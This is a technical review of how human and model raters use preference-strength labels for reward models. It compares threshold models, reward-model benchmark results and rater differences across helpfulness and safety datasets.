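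Without the rater terms, a few raters with unusual habits can shift the estimates for a whole domain, and ordinary differences between raters look like noise. Like the Rasch model, this model can separate domain effects from rater effects only if some raters label both safety and helpfulness pairs.

An analyst can estimate which variables need separate effects at each threshold instead of choosing them in advance. *Bayesian Model Choice in Cumulative Link Ordinal Regression Models* (McKinley, Morters and Wood, 2015) presents a method that estimates, for each variable, the probability that it needs these separate effects. The paper uses it on repeated body-condition scores, on a nine-point scale, for dogs in a South African township. Applied to preference labels, the method would estimate the probability that the domain changes the thresholds.

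A penalty on the differences between thresholds can serve a similar purpose. Stival, Andreella and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Impact of Environment on Health in Italy*, used one to analyse whether people thought their surroundings affected their health positively, negatively or not at all. The model separates the factors that lead people to answer positively from those that lead them to answer neutrally. In a comparison, the reward gap determines the direction of the preference, and the domain can only change how inclined raters are to choose the middle of the scale.

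### Impossible probabilities and rare labels

A partial proportional-odds model can produce negative probabilities if the effect of the gap differs between thresholds. Suppose that, at a gap of $g$, the log-odds of at least "better" are $g - 1.2$ and the log-odds of "much better" are $1.5g - 2.4$. The two lines cross at a gap of 2.4. At a gap of 4, the model gives a 94.3% chance of at least "better" and a 97.3% chance of "much better", so the probability of exactly "better" is −3.1%.

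Such a model can help when different qualities matter at different points on the scale. Okuno and Harada (2023), in *An interpretable neural network-based non-proportional odds model for ordinal regression*, give the example of restaurant ratings, where hygiene may matter most at the bottom and the choice of wine at the top. They use a neural network to vary each variable's effect along the scale and derive a condition that stops the curves from crossing within a chosen range. McKinley and colleagues also restrict their models to prevent crossings over a finite range.

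A model with a different equation for each threshold can produce crossing curves, and it no longer has a single perceived difference behind the label. *On Generalizing Cumulative Ordered Regression Models* concludes, according to Tutz and Berger, that no such generalisation can stay true to the spirit of the original model. Domain-specific thresholds avoid both problems as long as the gap has the same effect at every threshold. Because the domain is either helpfulness or safety, the curves for each domain stay parallel, and the analyst only has to keep each domain's thresholds in order. In this model, raters in both domains still perceive one difference but divide it up in different places.

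Rare labels are a more practical problem. Selman and colleagues also applied their models to a COVID-19 trial in which some outcome categories had very few patients or none. The model with a free effect at each threshold gave erratic estimates, while separate logistic regressions did not. In Harrell's example, two levels had only five or six patients each, so he merged them with their neighbours before fitting the flexible models. A developer with few "much better" labels for some harm type could merge them with "better", but would lose the threshold between the two. Enforcing order symmetry is a better first step, because the "much better" labels for A and B then both help to estimate a single threshold.

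### Learning the thresholds with the reward model

The discussion so far takes the reward gaps as given. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 that learn the gaps and a single set of thresholds together, by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the labels. One of their losses uses the label probabilities from the cumulative logit model. The other, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for each threshold where the gap falls on the wrong side, so confusing "much better" with "slightly better" gets a larger penalty than confusing it with "better".

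Afsharrad and colleagues penalized the sum of the squared thresholds to keep the thresholds from growing without limit, and tried penalty weights from 0 to 10. Training became unstable below 0.1, and weights between 0.1 and 5 worked best. At 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, with the largest jumps for "much better". The team excluded versions of the model saved during a jump, when the scores were also unreliable.

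They compared their losses with three simpler ones that build preference strength into the Bradley-Terry loss through hand-chosen margins, weights or soft labels. They tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of response pairs in which the better response is known. A model gets a pair right when it scores the better response higher. The table shows the method with the highest average accuracy. Where that method is not symmetric thresholds, the accuracy for symmetric thresholds is in brackets.

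| Language model and training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | Symmetric, 84.3% | All-threshold, 65.8% (65.1%) |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | Weights, 80.0% (77.9%) | Symmetric, 64.7% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | Soft labels, 80.7% (76.8%) | Symmetric, 63.7% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Symmetric, 80.7% | Symmetric, 67.6% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | Weights, 75.6% (74.9%) | Margins, 62.0% (60.1%) |
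| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | Symmetric, 76.4% | Symmetric, 61.5% |

Symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve comparisons, and a simpler loss had the best average in four. Symmetric thresholds also beat thresholds that could differ between A and B in ten of the twelve, which fits the argument from swapping the responses. But some leads are tiny, such as 0.2 percentage points over soft labels on RewardBench for Llama trained on HelpSteer3, and each result comes from a single random seed.

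These accuracies also reveal little about the thresholds, since a model can rank every pair correctly with badly placed ones. Predicting the strength of each preference is a stricter test. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with the simpler losses and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best of them predicted the exact label on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs 16.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the model that learned rewards and thresholds together. That model reached 60.2% on its training data, so it had partly memorised the labels.

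On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors and the symmetric model made 282. In these errors, the worse response outscored the better one by an average of 3.83 under Bradley-Terry and 0.50 under the symmetric model. Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller margin as evidence that the symmetric model's errors were less serious. But some of the drop may come from the penalty on the thresholds, which keeps all the scores small, so the two margins are not in the same units.

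### A shift in every label and a shift in one domain

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how errors in the strength labels affect training by altering 25% to 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels by one step. Accuracy barely changed. With all the labels altered, the symmetric model scored 84.6% on RewardBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.3% and 65.4% when trained on the original data. Replacing all the labels with random ones brought accuracy on both benchmarks close to chance.

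Afsharrad and colleagues' formula moves each label one step towards A or towards B with equal probability, although they describe the change as a systematic shift that the thresholds learn to absorb. "A slightly better" becomes either "A better" or "about the same", and no label switches from favouring one response to favouring the other. The test therefore adds random noise to the strength labels but mostly preserves which response wins, and the benchmarks score only the winner. It shows that the method tolerates imprecise strength labels, but it doesn't test raters who are consistently too generous or too strict.

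If every rater lowered the threshold for "much better" from 2.4 to 1.6, the model could learn the new threshold and leave all the gaps unchanged. If only safety raters lowered it, a single threshold could not fit both domains. Suppose the model used a threshold of 2.0, halfway between the two, and then chose gaps to match how often each pair was rated "much better". A helpfulness pair and a safety pair that both have a true gap of 1.5 would get estimated gaps of 1.1 and 1.9, respectively. Data on which response won would pull both estimates back towards 1.5, but the model could no longer fit both the winners and the strength ratings.

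### A loss with separate thresholds

Giving each domain its own thresholds takes only a small change to the loss. For comparison $i$, let $g_i$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the other, $d_i$ the domain, and $z_i$ the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The loss is

$$-\sum_i \log\left[\sigma(t_{z_i+1,\,d_i} - g_i) - \sigma(t_{z_i,\,d_i} - g_i)\right] + \lambda\sum_k \bar t_k^{\,2} + \mu\sum_{d,k}\left(t_{k,d} - \bar t_k\right)^2$$

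where $t_{4,d}$ is infinite and $\bar t_k$ is the average of the two domains' thresholds for label $k$. For an "about the same" label, the expression in square brackets becomes $\sigma(t_{1,d_i} - g_i) - \sigma(-t_{1,d_i} - g_i)$. Measuring the gap from the chosen response builds in order symmetry. To keep the thresholds in order, the developer can use the method of Afsharrad and colleagues, which starts from a positive number and adds a positive amount for each further threshold.

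The penalty with weight $\lambda$ works as before, and the added penalty, with weight $\mu$, pulls the two domains' thresholds toward each other. If $\mu$ is very large, the domains share one set of thresholds, and if it is zero, their thresholds are free to differ. A value in between works like a hierarchical model, in which the thresholds for a domain with few labels stay close to the average unless its data clearly support different ones.

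In the running example, a rater calls the chosen response "much better" when the current gap is 1.5. This label adds 1.24 to the loss for a helpfulness pair, whose threshold is 2.4, and 0.74 for a safety pair, whose threshold is 1.6. It also pushes the gap wider more strongly for helpfulness (0.71 against 0.52), because raters use "much better" less readily there, which makes it stronger evidence of a large gap.

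The new loss doesn't settle what the thresholds mean, because noisier safety raters can still look like raters with lower thresholds. The model can also overfit by using the extra thresholds, so the developer should compare it with the shared-threshold version on held-out labels, separately for each domain, and check how well it predicts the share of labels at each strength as well as which response wins. This comparison requires strength labels from both domains. HelpSteer3 largely leaves out safety, so the thresholds that Afsharrad and colleagues learned from it describe almost entirely how people use the labels for other kinds of judgment, even though both benchmarks include safety questions.

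## Do helpfulness and safety labels behave differently in existing data?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether helpfulness and safety raters use the same thresholds for "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues come closest by estimating thresholds from real labels, but they fit one set per dataset, and neither dataset has a separate safety domain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that how far a label reflects a stable preference varies with the task, the content and the annotator, and that researchers don't yet have tools to measure this for any given label.

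The existing evidence is indirect. In one large dataset from 2023, the strongest label seems to mark a clearer difference in safety than in helpfulness, though different thresholds for using that label are only one possible reason.

### Accuracy by label in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model mainly for safety and another mainly for helpfulness. For each strength label, they measured how often each model gave the higher score to the response the rater had chosen. On pairs labelled "significantly better", the top of their scale, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time on safety data, and the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time on helpfulness data.

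That comparison changes both the model and the data. The helpfulness model scored 89.9% on the "significantly better" safety pairs, so about two thirds of the difference remains when the same model is used on both sets of pairs.

Log-odds make the four labels easier to compare. Because log-odds equal the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a model's accuracy are a rough stand-in for the typical gap behind a label, as far as that model can detect it. These are the figures for the helpfulness model:

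| Label | Safety accuracy | Log-odds | Helpfulness accuracy | Log-odds | Ratio of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 89.9% | 2.19 | 80.7% | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Better | 73.2% | 1.00 | 67.5% | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Slightly better | 63.8% | 0.57 | 60.9% | 0.44 | 1.28 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 0.18 | 54.7% | 0.19 | 0.96 |

The last column falls from 1.53 to 0.96. It would be roughly constant if each safety label marked a gap that was a fixed multiple of the helpfulness gap. The two domains look similar at the bottom of the scale and differ more towards the top, as they would if safety raters reserved "significantly better" for larger differences.

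The trend is less certain than it looks. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 batches for testing but did not report how many pairs each accuracy figure is based on. If each were based on 1,500 pairs, a constant ratio of about 1.45 would fit all four rows within sampling error. The difference in the top row would still be far too large to be due to chance.

The helpfulness model scored 63.2% across all the helpfulness test pairs and 62.8% across all the safety ones. If the safety pairs had had the same mix of labels as the helpfulness pairs, it would have averaged 66% or 67% on safety, given its accuracy for each label. The safety test set must therefore have had weaker labels overall, assuming that the averages count every pair equally. Strong labels were probably rarer in safety, and the model was more accurate on the pairs that received them than on helpfulness pairs with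 the same labels. A higher threshold for the top safety label would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary thresholds applied to a set in which most pairs contain similar responses and a few contain very different ones.

### Does the top safety label mark crossing the line?

The stark contrasts in Meta's safety data are easy to identify, because raters also recorded which responses were safe. Touvron and colleagues report the safety model's accuracy for each combination:

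| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of safety data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

The 94.3% for pairs that cross the safety line equals the model's accuracy on "significantly better" safety pairs. This may be a coincidence, or the two groups may consist largely of the same pairs.

A rough calculation shows how large the overlap could be, assuming the model's accuracy depends only on the label. The model is 56.9% accurate when both responses are safe, barely above its 55.3% on "negligibly better" safety pairs, so at most 4% of the pairs with two safe responses could be labeled "significantly better". The limit is 12% when both are unsafe. When one response is safe and the other is unsafe, the model is 94.3% accurate, so nearly all of those pairs would need the "significantly better" label.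 They would make up at least three quarters of all such labels in safety.

But accuracy probably doesn't depend only on the label. A reward model may easily distinguish a refusal from a scam email whether the rater called the refusal "significantly better" or just "better". Meta's filter against unsafe preferences, which wasn't applied to the helpfulness data, also made these pairs easier, because a model that only detected unsafe text would always be right on the pairs that were left.

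The safety model also had an extra training objective that taught it to recognise unsafe responses. This made little difference here, as a version without it still scored 93.0% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

Counting the strength labels in each of the three groups would answer the question, but the accuracy tables don't include these counts. If most "significantly better" labels in safety come from pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the label is close to a yes-or-no judgment about policy, and there is little to learn from it about how much worse one unsafe response is than another.

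### Why model accuracy cannot settle the matter

Accuracy depends much more on the pairs than on the thresholds. A perfect model always picks the response with the higher reward. If every pair has a reward gap of 1.5 and raters follow the cumulative logit model with the running example's threshold of 2.4 for "much better", the perfect model agrees with the rater on 94% of the pairs labelled "much better". Lowering the threshold to 1.6 reduces agreement only to 92%, but keeping the threshold at 2.4 and shrinking the gaps to 0.5 reduces it to 71%. An analyst who saw accuracy fall from 94% to 71% could therefore infer a lot about the pairs, but almost nothing about how raters use the label.

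Real reward models add a further problem, since they may have learned one domain better than the other. Repeating the log-odds calculation with Meta's safety model makes this plain:

| Label | Ratio of safety to helpfulness log-odds, helpfulness model | Same ratio, safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Better | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Slightly better | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 1.0 | 2.4 |

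Both columns use the same raters, pairs and labels, so the raters' thresholds can't have changed when a different model scored the responses. Most of the rise reflects the safety model's low accuracy on helpfulness, which was only 64.6% on the "significantly better" pairs.

The helpfulness model gives a fairer comparison, but not a neutral one, because its training data included all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and only some of the safety ones. Nobody knows how well it would have done on each domain with equal amounts of data. Both models show the largest ratio at the top label, which mildly supports the idea that one scale is stretched unevenly relative to the other, though the filter on unsafe preferences could also explain part of this pattern.

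### Strong labels became rarer over time

Touvron and colleagues also report that, over Meta's 14 weekly batches, the share of pairs labelled "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically while the share labelled "significantly better" fell. They attribute this to the chat models improving between batches, which left raters choosing between two equally good responses.

That explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the thresholds to have changed. But Meta also added raters over time, asked them for more complex prompts and collected more long conversations. The average example grew from 547 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

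According to range-frequency theory, raters who see mostly similar pairs should start to call smaller differences "significantly better", which would keep the share of strong labels from falling. That share still fell in Meta's data, so either the raters adjusted only partly, or new raters kept joining who had never seen the earlier, more uneven pairs.

Because of the drift, a comparison between domains depends on when each domain's data was collected. The last four batches contain 55% of all the comparisons. If Meta collected proportionally more safety data early or late, the two domains would have different label shares even if the same people had labelled both with fixed thresholds.

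### Two peaks and one peak in HelpSteer3

Label use in HelpSteer3 varies a lot between domains, even though none of them is safety. Wang and colleagues plotted the final preference scores, from −3 to 3, for each part of the dataset. The general, science and coding parts each have two peaks, near −2 and 2, so one response is typically judged "better". The multilingual part has a single peak near 0, as HelpSteer2 does.

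| Data | Company supplying raters | Source of prompts | Shape | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | Two peaks | 2.04 |
| Science | Scale AI | WildChat | Two peaks | 2.06 |
| Coding | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two peaks | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One peak | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One peak | 1.72 |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments than Translated's raters. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, because ShareGPT users wrote them before April 2023, when models were weaker and people asked for less. Easier prompts would make the responses differ less.

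Neither explanation works alone. HelpSteer2 has one peak even though Scale AI also supplied its raters, and the coding data have two peaks even though their prompts also came from ShareGPT. Perhaps Scale AI changed its training between the two datasets, or coding responses differ more than others because a program either runs or fails. The table isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, since no two rows differ in only one respect.

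The central peak also comes partly from how the labels were processed. Raters couldn't choose a tie, so a score of 0 means that their labels roughly cancelled out, as −1, −1 and 1 do. In HelpSteer2, 22% of the pairs scored 0. A tall central peak can therefore mean that raters disagreed about which response was slightly better, rather than that each rater saw no difference.

These distributions show that domain, rater pool and material tend to change together in real collections. They therefore don't show that a "better" from a multilingual rater marks a bigger difference than one from a coding rater, and a raw difference between helpfulness and safety labels would be ambiguous for the same reason.

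### The same responses read and heard

A controlled experiment can separate these factors. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared text with speech, rather than helpfulness with safety. They used 100 prompts with two responses each, and randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. Each participant scored both responses on a slider from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden, and then chose a winner or declared a tie. The analysis covers 94 people, and about nine people judged each response in each format.

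When readers picked a winner, their two scores differed by 41.7 points on average. When listeners picked one, their scores differed by 27.9 points, a third less. The medians were 34 for readers and 20 for listeners. Both groups judged the same content and were randomly assigned to read or listen, so the format must have caused the smaller gap among listeners.

Broukhim and colleagues describe this as a narrower decision threshold for audio, but their figures may not show that. The average score difference when people state a preference depends both on how far apart their scores generally are and on how large a difference they still call a tie. If listeners gave the two responses more similar scores, the average would fall even if the threshold stayed the same. A lower threshold should also have left only very small differences among the ties, but the average difference in a tie was slightly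 larger for listeners (3.9 points) than for readers (3.3).

Listening also seems to have changed what people preferred. The same response had the higher average score in both formats for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Length helped responses more in text than in speech. Listeners' written comments more often mentioned the user and being helped, while readers' comments more often mentioned detail. So part of the effect may come from listeners and readers judging different qualities.

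Small changes in presentation also affected the results. In follow-up tests on 30 prompts, two other fairly even voices gave results close to the original voice's, but a more expressive one closed about 61% of the gap between the original voice and text. Using a different voice for each speaker in the earlier conversation, instead of one voice for both, closed about 68% of that gap.

The experiment is relevant to preference-strength labels because it shows that the same answer can correspond to different average differences when only the setting changes. It doesn't show which way safety labels would shift, or by how much, because the researchers removed offensive material and left out safety and refusal scenarios. Participants also chose only a winner or a tie, without the option to say "slightly" or "much".

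### Are safety raters noisier?

Noisier safety raters could look like raters with lower thresholds, so agreement rates in each domain matter. They are available for two datasets with separate helpfulness and safety preferences. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained a chat model on the two kinds of feedback separately, raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments. In *BeaverTails*, agreement was 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for safety.

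If two raters each pick the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Assuming for simplicity that the gap between the two responses is the same in every pair, the 69.0% agreement rate for helpfulness corresponds to a gap of 1.44 in units of noise, and the 66.5% rate for safety corresponds to 1.31. The *BeaverTails* rates give 1.09 for helpfulness and 1.01 for safety. In both datasets, the safety gap is 7% to 9% smaller than the helpfulness gap, relative to the noise.

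That is far from the doubled noise in the running example. However, safety raters could be twice as noisy and still agree this often if the safety gaps were nearly twice as large. These datasets also have no strength labels, so they provide no direct evidence about thresholds.

In *Safe RLHF*, agreement fell to 61.7% when raters gave one overall preference instead of separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. People seem to agree less about how to trade safety against helpfulness than about either quality alone.

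### Data that could support a direct test

MultiPref is the most promising public dataset for comparing helpfulness and safety judgments. Four people judged each pair, giving separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Because the same people judged the same pairs in both domains, the comparison avoids the differences in people and material that make Llama 2 and HelpSteer3 hard to interpret. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) code all three preferences on the same five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), so both domains have a tie and two strengths in each direction.

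In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs on which raters chose opposite responses. Safety concerns contributed to 16% of these disagreements in MultiPref, and differences between two refusals contributed to 20%. Neither cause appeared in their HelpSteer2 sample.

An analyst could fit separate thresholds for helpfulness and harmlessness while allowing for each rater's habits in using the scale. With two positive thresholds per domain, the analyst could test one ratio that doesn't depend on the noise, as on the HelpSteer scale.

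Keeping the rater the same is important. Pan and colleagues took 2,707 comparisons in which the three separate preferences didn't conflict and checked whether they predicted the rater's overall choice. Predictions from the rater's own answers were wrong 0.6% of the time, while predictions from the average answers of the other three raters were wrong 28.8% of the time. Using one other rater instead of an average gave a similar result, so averaging didn't cause the higher error rate. This analysis used only the direction of each preference, but it suggests that differences between people could easily hide a difference between domains.

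The very low 0.6% may also mean that raters decide which response they like and then give it the better mark on everything. If so, a clear preference on helpfulness would raise the harmlessness label too, and the two sets of thresholds would look more alike than if separate raters judged each quality.

Noise and the choice of prompts would also limit the test. Zhang and colleagues report agreement on overall preferences of 0.27 for MultiPref, compared with 0.39 for HelpSteer2's unfiltered scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of MultiPref's prompts are ordinary user requests, so raters probably judged many pairs tied on harmlessness, which would leave few clear preferences for estimating the upper threshold. *ResponseRank* compared MultiPref's overall strength labels only within each rater's own answers, yet using them raised accuracy on a benchmark by just 0.6 percentage points, which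 could have been chance.

HUMAINE, another dataset that Pan and colleagues analyse, is larger, with over 51,000 comparisons. People judged each pair on four criteria, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The data record only a winner or a tie, so they could show whether people declare ties more readily on safety, but not where people draw the line between "better" and "much better".

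## Do rater pools and harm types shift the thresholds?

Most evidence on how different people use rating scales comes from severity ratings, in which a person scores how harmful a single image, comment or conversation is. Preference-strength labels compare two responses, so only some of these findings apply to them.

A rater might perceive harm levels of 1 and 3 in two responses. A colleague who finds everything one point worse perceives 2 and 4. The colleague's severity ratings are higher, but the difference is still 2, so both people should choose the same preference label. A third rater who perceives 2 and 6 sees a difference twice as large and will choose "much better" more often.

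| Rater's habit | Severity ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Finds everything more harmful | All ratings rise | No change, unless it moves one response across the rater's line between safe and unsafe |
| Favours the ends of the scale | More extreme ratings | More "much better" labels, whichever response wins |
| Judges erratically | Ratings scatter | Labels scatter, and the winner sometimes changes |
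| Cares more about one kind of harm | Items change order | The winner can change |

General strictness, which many studies report, therefore matters less for preference labels than for severity ratings.

### Response styles

A response style is a person's habit of using a survey scale in a particular way whatever the question. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024), who study self-reports of health, distinguish people who favour one end of the scale, both ends, or the middle. They note that favouring the middle is especially common among Asian respondents. They also found that people differ in these habits when answering on a slider, so replacing the labels with a slider would not remove the problem.

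Raters who favour the ends of a comparison scale have a lower threshold for calling either option "much better", as in Tutz and Berger's location-shift model. If a developer recruits helpfulness raters in one country and safety raters in another, a difference in this response style alone could give helpfulness and safety different thresholds.

Differences in response style can also look like differences in values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measures how closely Europeans' survey answers match those of language models. As a check, it includes an artificial model that always picks the midpoint of the scale. That model's answers don't reflect any values, so if one social group seems closer to it than another, the cause must be how the groups use the scale.

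A common correction is to standardise each person's answers. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) collected 36 ratings from 1 to 5 from each participant and measured extreme response style by the share of 1s and 5s. It then subtracted each person's average rating, divided by that person's standard deviation and compared the cultural groups again. Applying this to preference labels would assume that every rater saw equally varied pairs. It would also erase real differences, because a rater who perceived larger gaps would look the same as one who exaggerated them.

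### Whose scores follow severity?

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, ask whether a higher score from a group of raters means a more serious violation. They use two measures to compare scores from 0 to 4 with a yes-or-no reference for whether each item is unsafe.

One measure, monotonic precision area, captures tracking, or whether the share of unsafe items grows from each score to the next. If 10% of the items a group scores 1 are unsafe, and 40% of those it scores 2 or 3 are, the step from 2 to 3 adds nothing to the measure. The other, weighted recall area, measures separation as the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one, with ties counting as failures.

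Neither measure shows where a threshold lies. In simulations, Mishra and colleagues moved many of the raters' scores down the scale, which lowered separation considerably but hardly affected tracking. Poor tracking is therefore a sign of something other than general leniency.

The main dataset comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a collection of ratings of AI-generated images. Its raters are divided into 30 groups, one for each combination of ethnicity, age and gender. Five trained experts also judged each image using written guidelines. Measured against the experts' judgments, scores from Latinx and East Asian groups tracked severity least closely, although these groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others.

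Mishra and colleagues then used the rest of the crowd as the reference for each group. This time, the Black groups had the lowest results on both measures. They suggest that the crowd's collective judgment misses how historically marginalised groups perceive harm, while the experts' guidelines cover it. The groups' own scores were the same in both analyses, so a low result means that a group disagrees with a particular reference, not that it rates carelessly.

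The other dataset contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, again with the crowd as the reference. Tracking was weakest among LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, perhaps because the comments came from websites where people of that age are most active.

### Bias, sexual content and violence

An appendix breaks down the image results by violation type, with the experts as the reference. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five ethnic groups.

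| Violation | Tracking | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.34 (Latinx) to 0.45 (White) | 0.62 (Latinx) to 0.66 (East Asian) |
| Violent | 0.25 (East and South Asian) to 0.31 (White) | 0.50 (East Asian) to 0.55 (Latinx) |
| Bias | 0.18 (South Asian) to 0.21 (Black) | 0.48 (Black) to 0.54 (Latinx) |

The type of harm made more difference than the rater's ethnicity, since the tracking ranges don't overlap. Men and women hardly differed. Generation X, the oldest age group, tracked best for sexual content and bias. Mishra and colleagues say the results for bias were low because it is harder to judge objectively.

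The mix of images could also be responsible. If half the images are unsafe, the unsafe share might rise from 25% at a low score to 75% at a high one. If only a tenth are unsafe and the raters behave the same way, the share rises from 4% to 25%. A harm type with few unsafe images therefore gets a lower tracking result even when the raters haven't changed. Separation doesn't depend on the share of unsafe images, and on that measure bias and violence are close, while sexual content still differs from both.

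These results measure how well the crowd's scores match the guidelines for each harm type. They don't show whether a 3 for violence means as much harm as a 3 for bias, which is similar to asking whether "much better" means the same thing for safety and helpfulness.

### One scale for all raters

Mishra and colleagues avoid Rasch-type models because they object to placing all raters on one underlying scale. Such a model treats every answer as a reading of the same severity, so if a group ranks harms differently, the difference counts as error. Mishra and colleagues instead model each rater as having a personal perception of severity, and the analyst doesn't have to calibrate these perceptions against each other.

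Rasch analysts reply that a common scale doesn't require raters to agree. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* that each rater only has to interpret the questions consistently. A strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers about the same comment, and the many-facet model allows for this difference.

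That answers only part of the objection. One severity number can represent a rater who is stricter about everything, but not one who ranks the comments differently. Kennedy and colleagues also used fit statistics to help identify and remove raters who gave poor-quality labels. Such a filter could exclude people with a coherent minority view along with careless raters. But without a common scale, an analyst can't test whether two groups start saying "much better" at the same amount of difference.

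Kennedy and colleagues built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol analyse. For the corpus, 11,143 US crowd workers labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with each worker labelling 26. The estimates of each rater's severity had a reliability of 94%, so the differences between raters were largely real rather than due to chance.

The ten questions ranged from sentiment and respect, through insult and humiliation, to dehumanization, violence and genocide. The sentiment and respect questions kept all five possible answers, but those on dehumanization, violence and genocide worked better with only two. If comparisons behave the same way, raters could distinguish "better" from "much better" when judging rudeness but use the two labels almost interchangeably when judging threats.

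### Language models as raters

Sachdeva and Boudol put the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine were less "severe" than the median human, meaning they flagged hateful features more readily. Across a wider set of 33 models, severity correlated with capability (0.52), so more capable models tended to flag these features less readily.

The models' thresholds on the dehumanization, violence and genocide questions were in no consistent order. Yet the models agreed closely with one another on most questions, including violence, where agreement was 0.758 out of a possible 1. Raters can agree closely without using the middle of the scale. If nearly all of them choose "strongly disagree" for most comments and "strongly agree" for the same few, their agreement is high, but the answers in between don't mark distinct levels. A developer who checked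 only agreement would miss the disordered thresholds.

Severity also varied from question to question. The models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, and generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or supported violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol's reading of the largest disagreements suggests that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did. Reversing the question order made four of the models significantly less likely to give a higher answer, cutting the odds by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

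How readily the models flagged a comment also depended on which group it targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant shift.

Much of this would disappear in a comparison. If both responses insult Muslims, the shift applies to both and cancels out. If one insults them and the other is a refusal, the shift applies only to the insult, so the rater perceives a wider difference. The rater may then choose a different label even though the threshold for "much better" hasn't changed.

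### Inconsistent raters

Raters with different thresholds can each be consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, illustrate a related problem with the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three might give the same answers a month later, so a repeat test wouldn't reveal that they are measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance. They argue that it calls for a better question, whereas a real difference in values may call for models tailored to different people.

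Their experiments deal mainly with inconsistency. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, one person saw the same greeting and friendly reply three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of each PluriHarms rater's ratings within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread expected if the prompts were grouped at random. Raters whose spread was large relative to that baseline counted as inconsistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they simulated drawing five raters at a time, with the cutoff for "harmful"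 set at 50. Seventeen prompts changed label when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did.

Inconsistency adds noise to ratings without moving the threshold. The next table shows three hypothetical raters judging a pair with a reward gap of 2.

| Rater | Threshold for "much better" | Noise | Says "much better" | Gives a different answer on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
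| Steady and generous | 1.6 | 0.1 | 98% | 4% |
| Steady and strict | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2% | 4% |
| Erratic | 2.4 | 2 | 45% | 50% |

A repeat test would catch only the erratic rater. Removing that person leaves two raters who almost always disagree about this pair.

Filtering raters can still shift a pool's average threshold by accident. If the remaining raters are stricter about harm, as they were in PluriHarms, the labels change even though no rater's own threshold has changed.

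Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency measure also partly reflects how people define harm. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 20 to every prompt about privacy counts as very consistent. Someone who scores a question about the history of weapons differently from a request for instructions counts as less consistent, because their scores vary more within the topic. Some labels may therefore have flipped because people who judged each prompt on its details were removed.

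### Groups, individuals and degrees of harm

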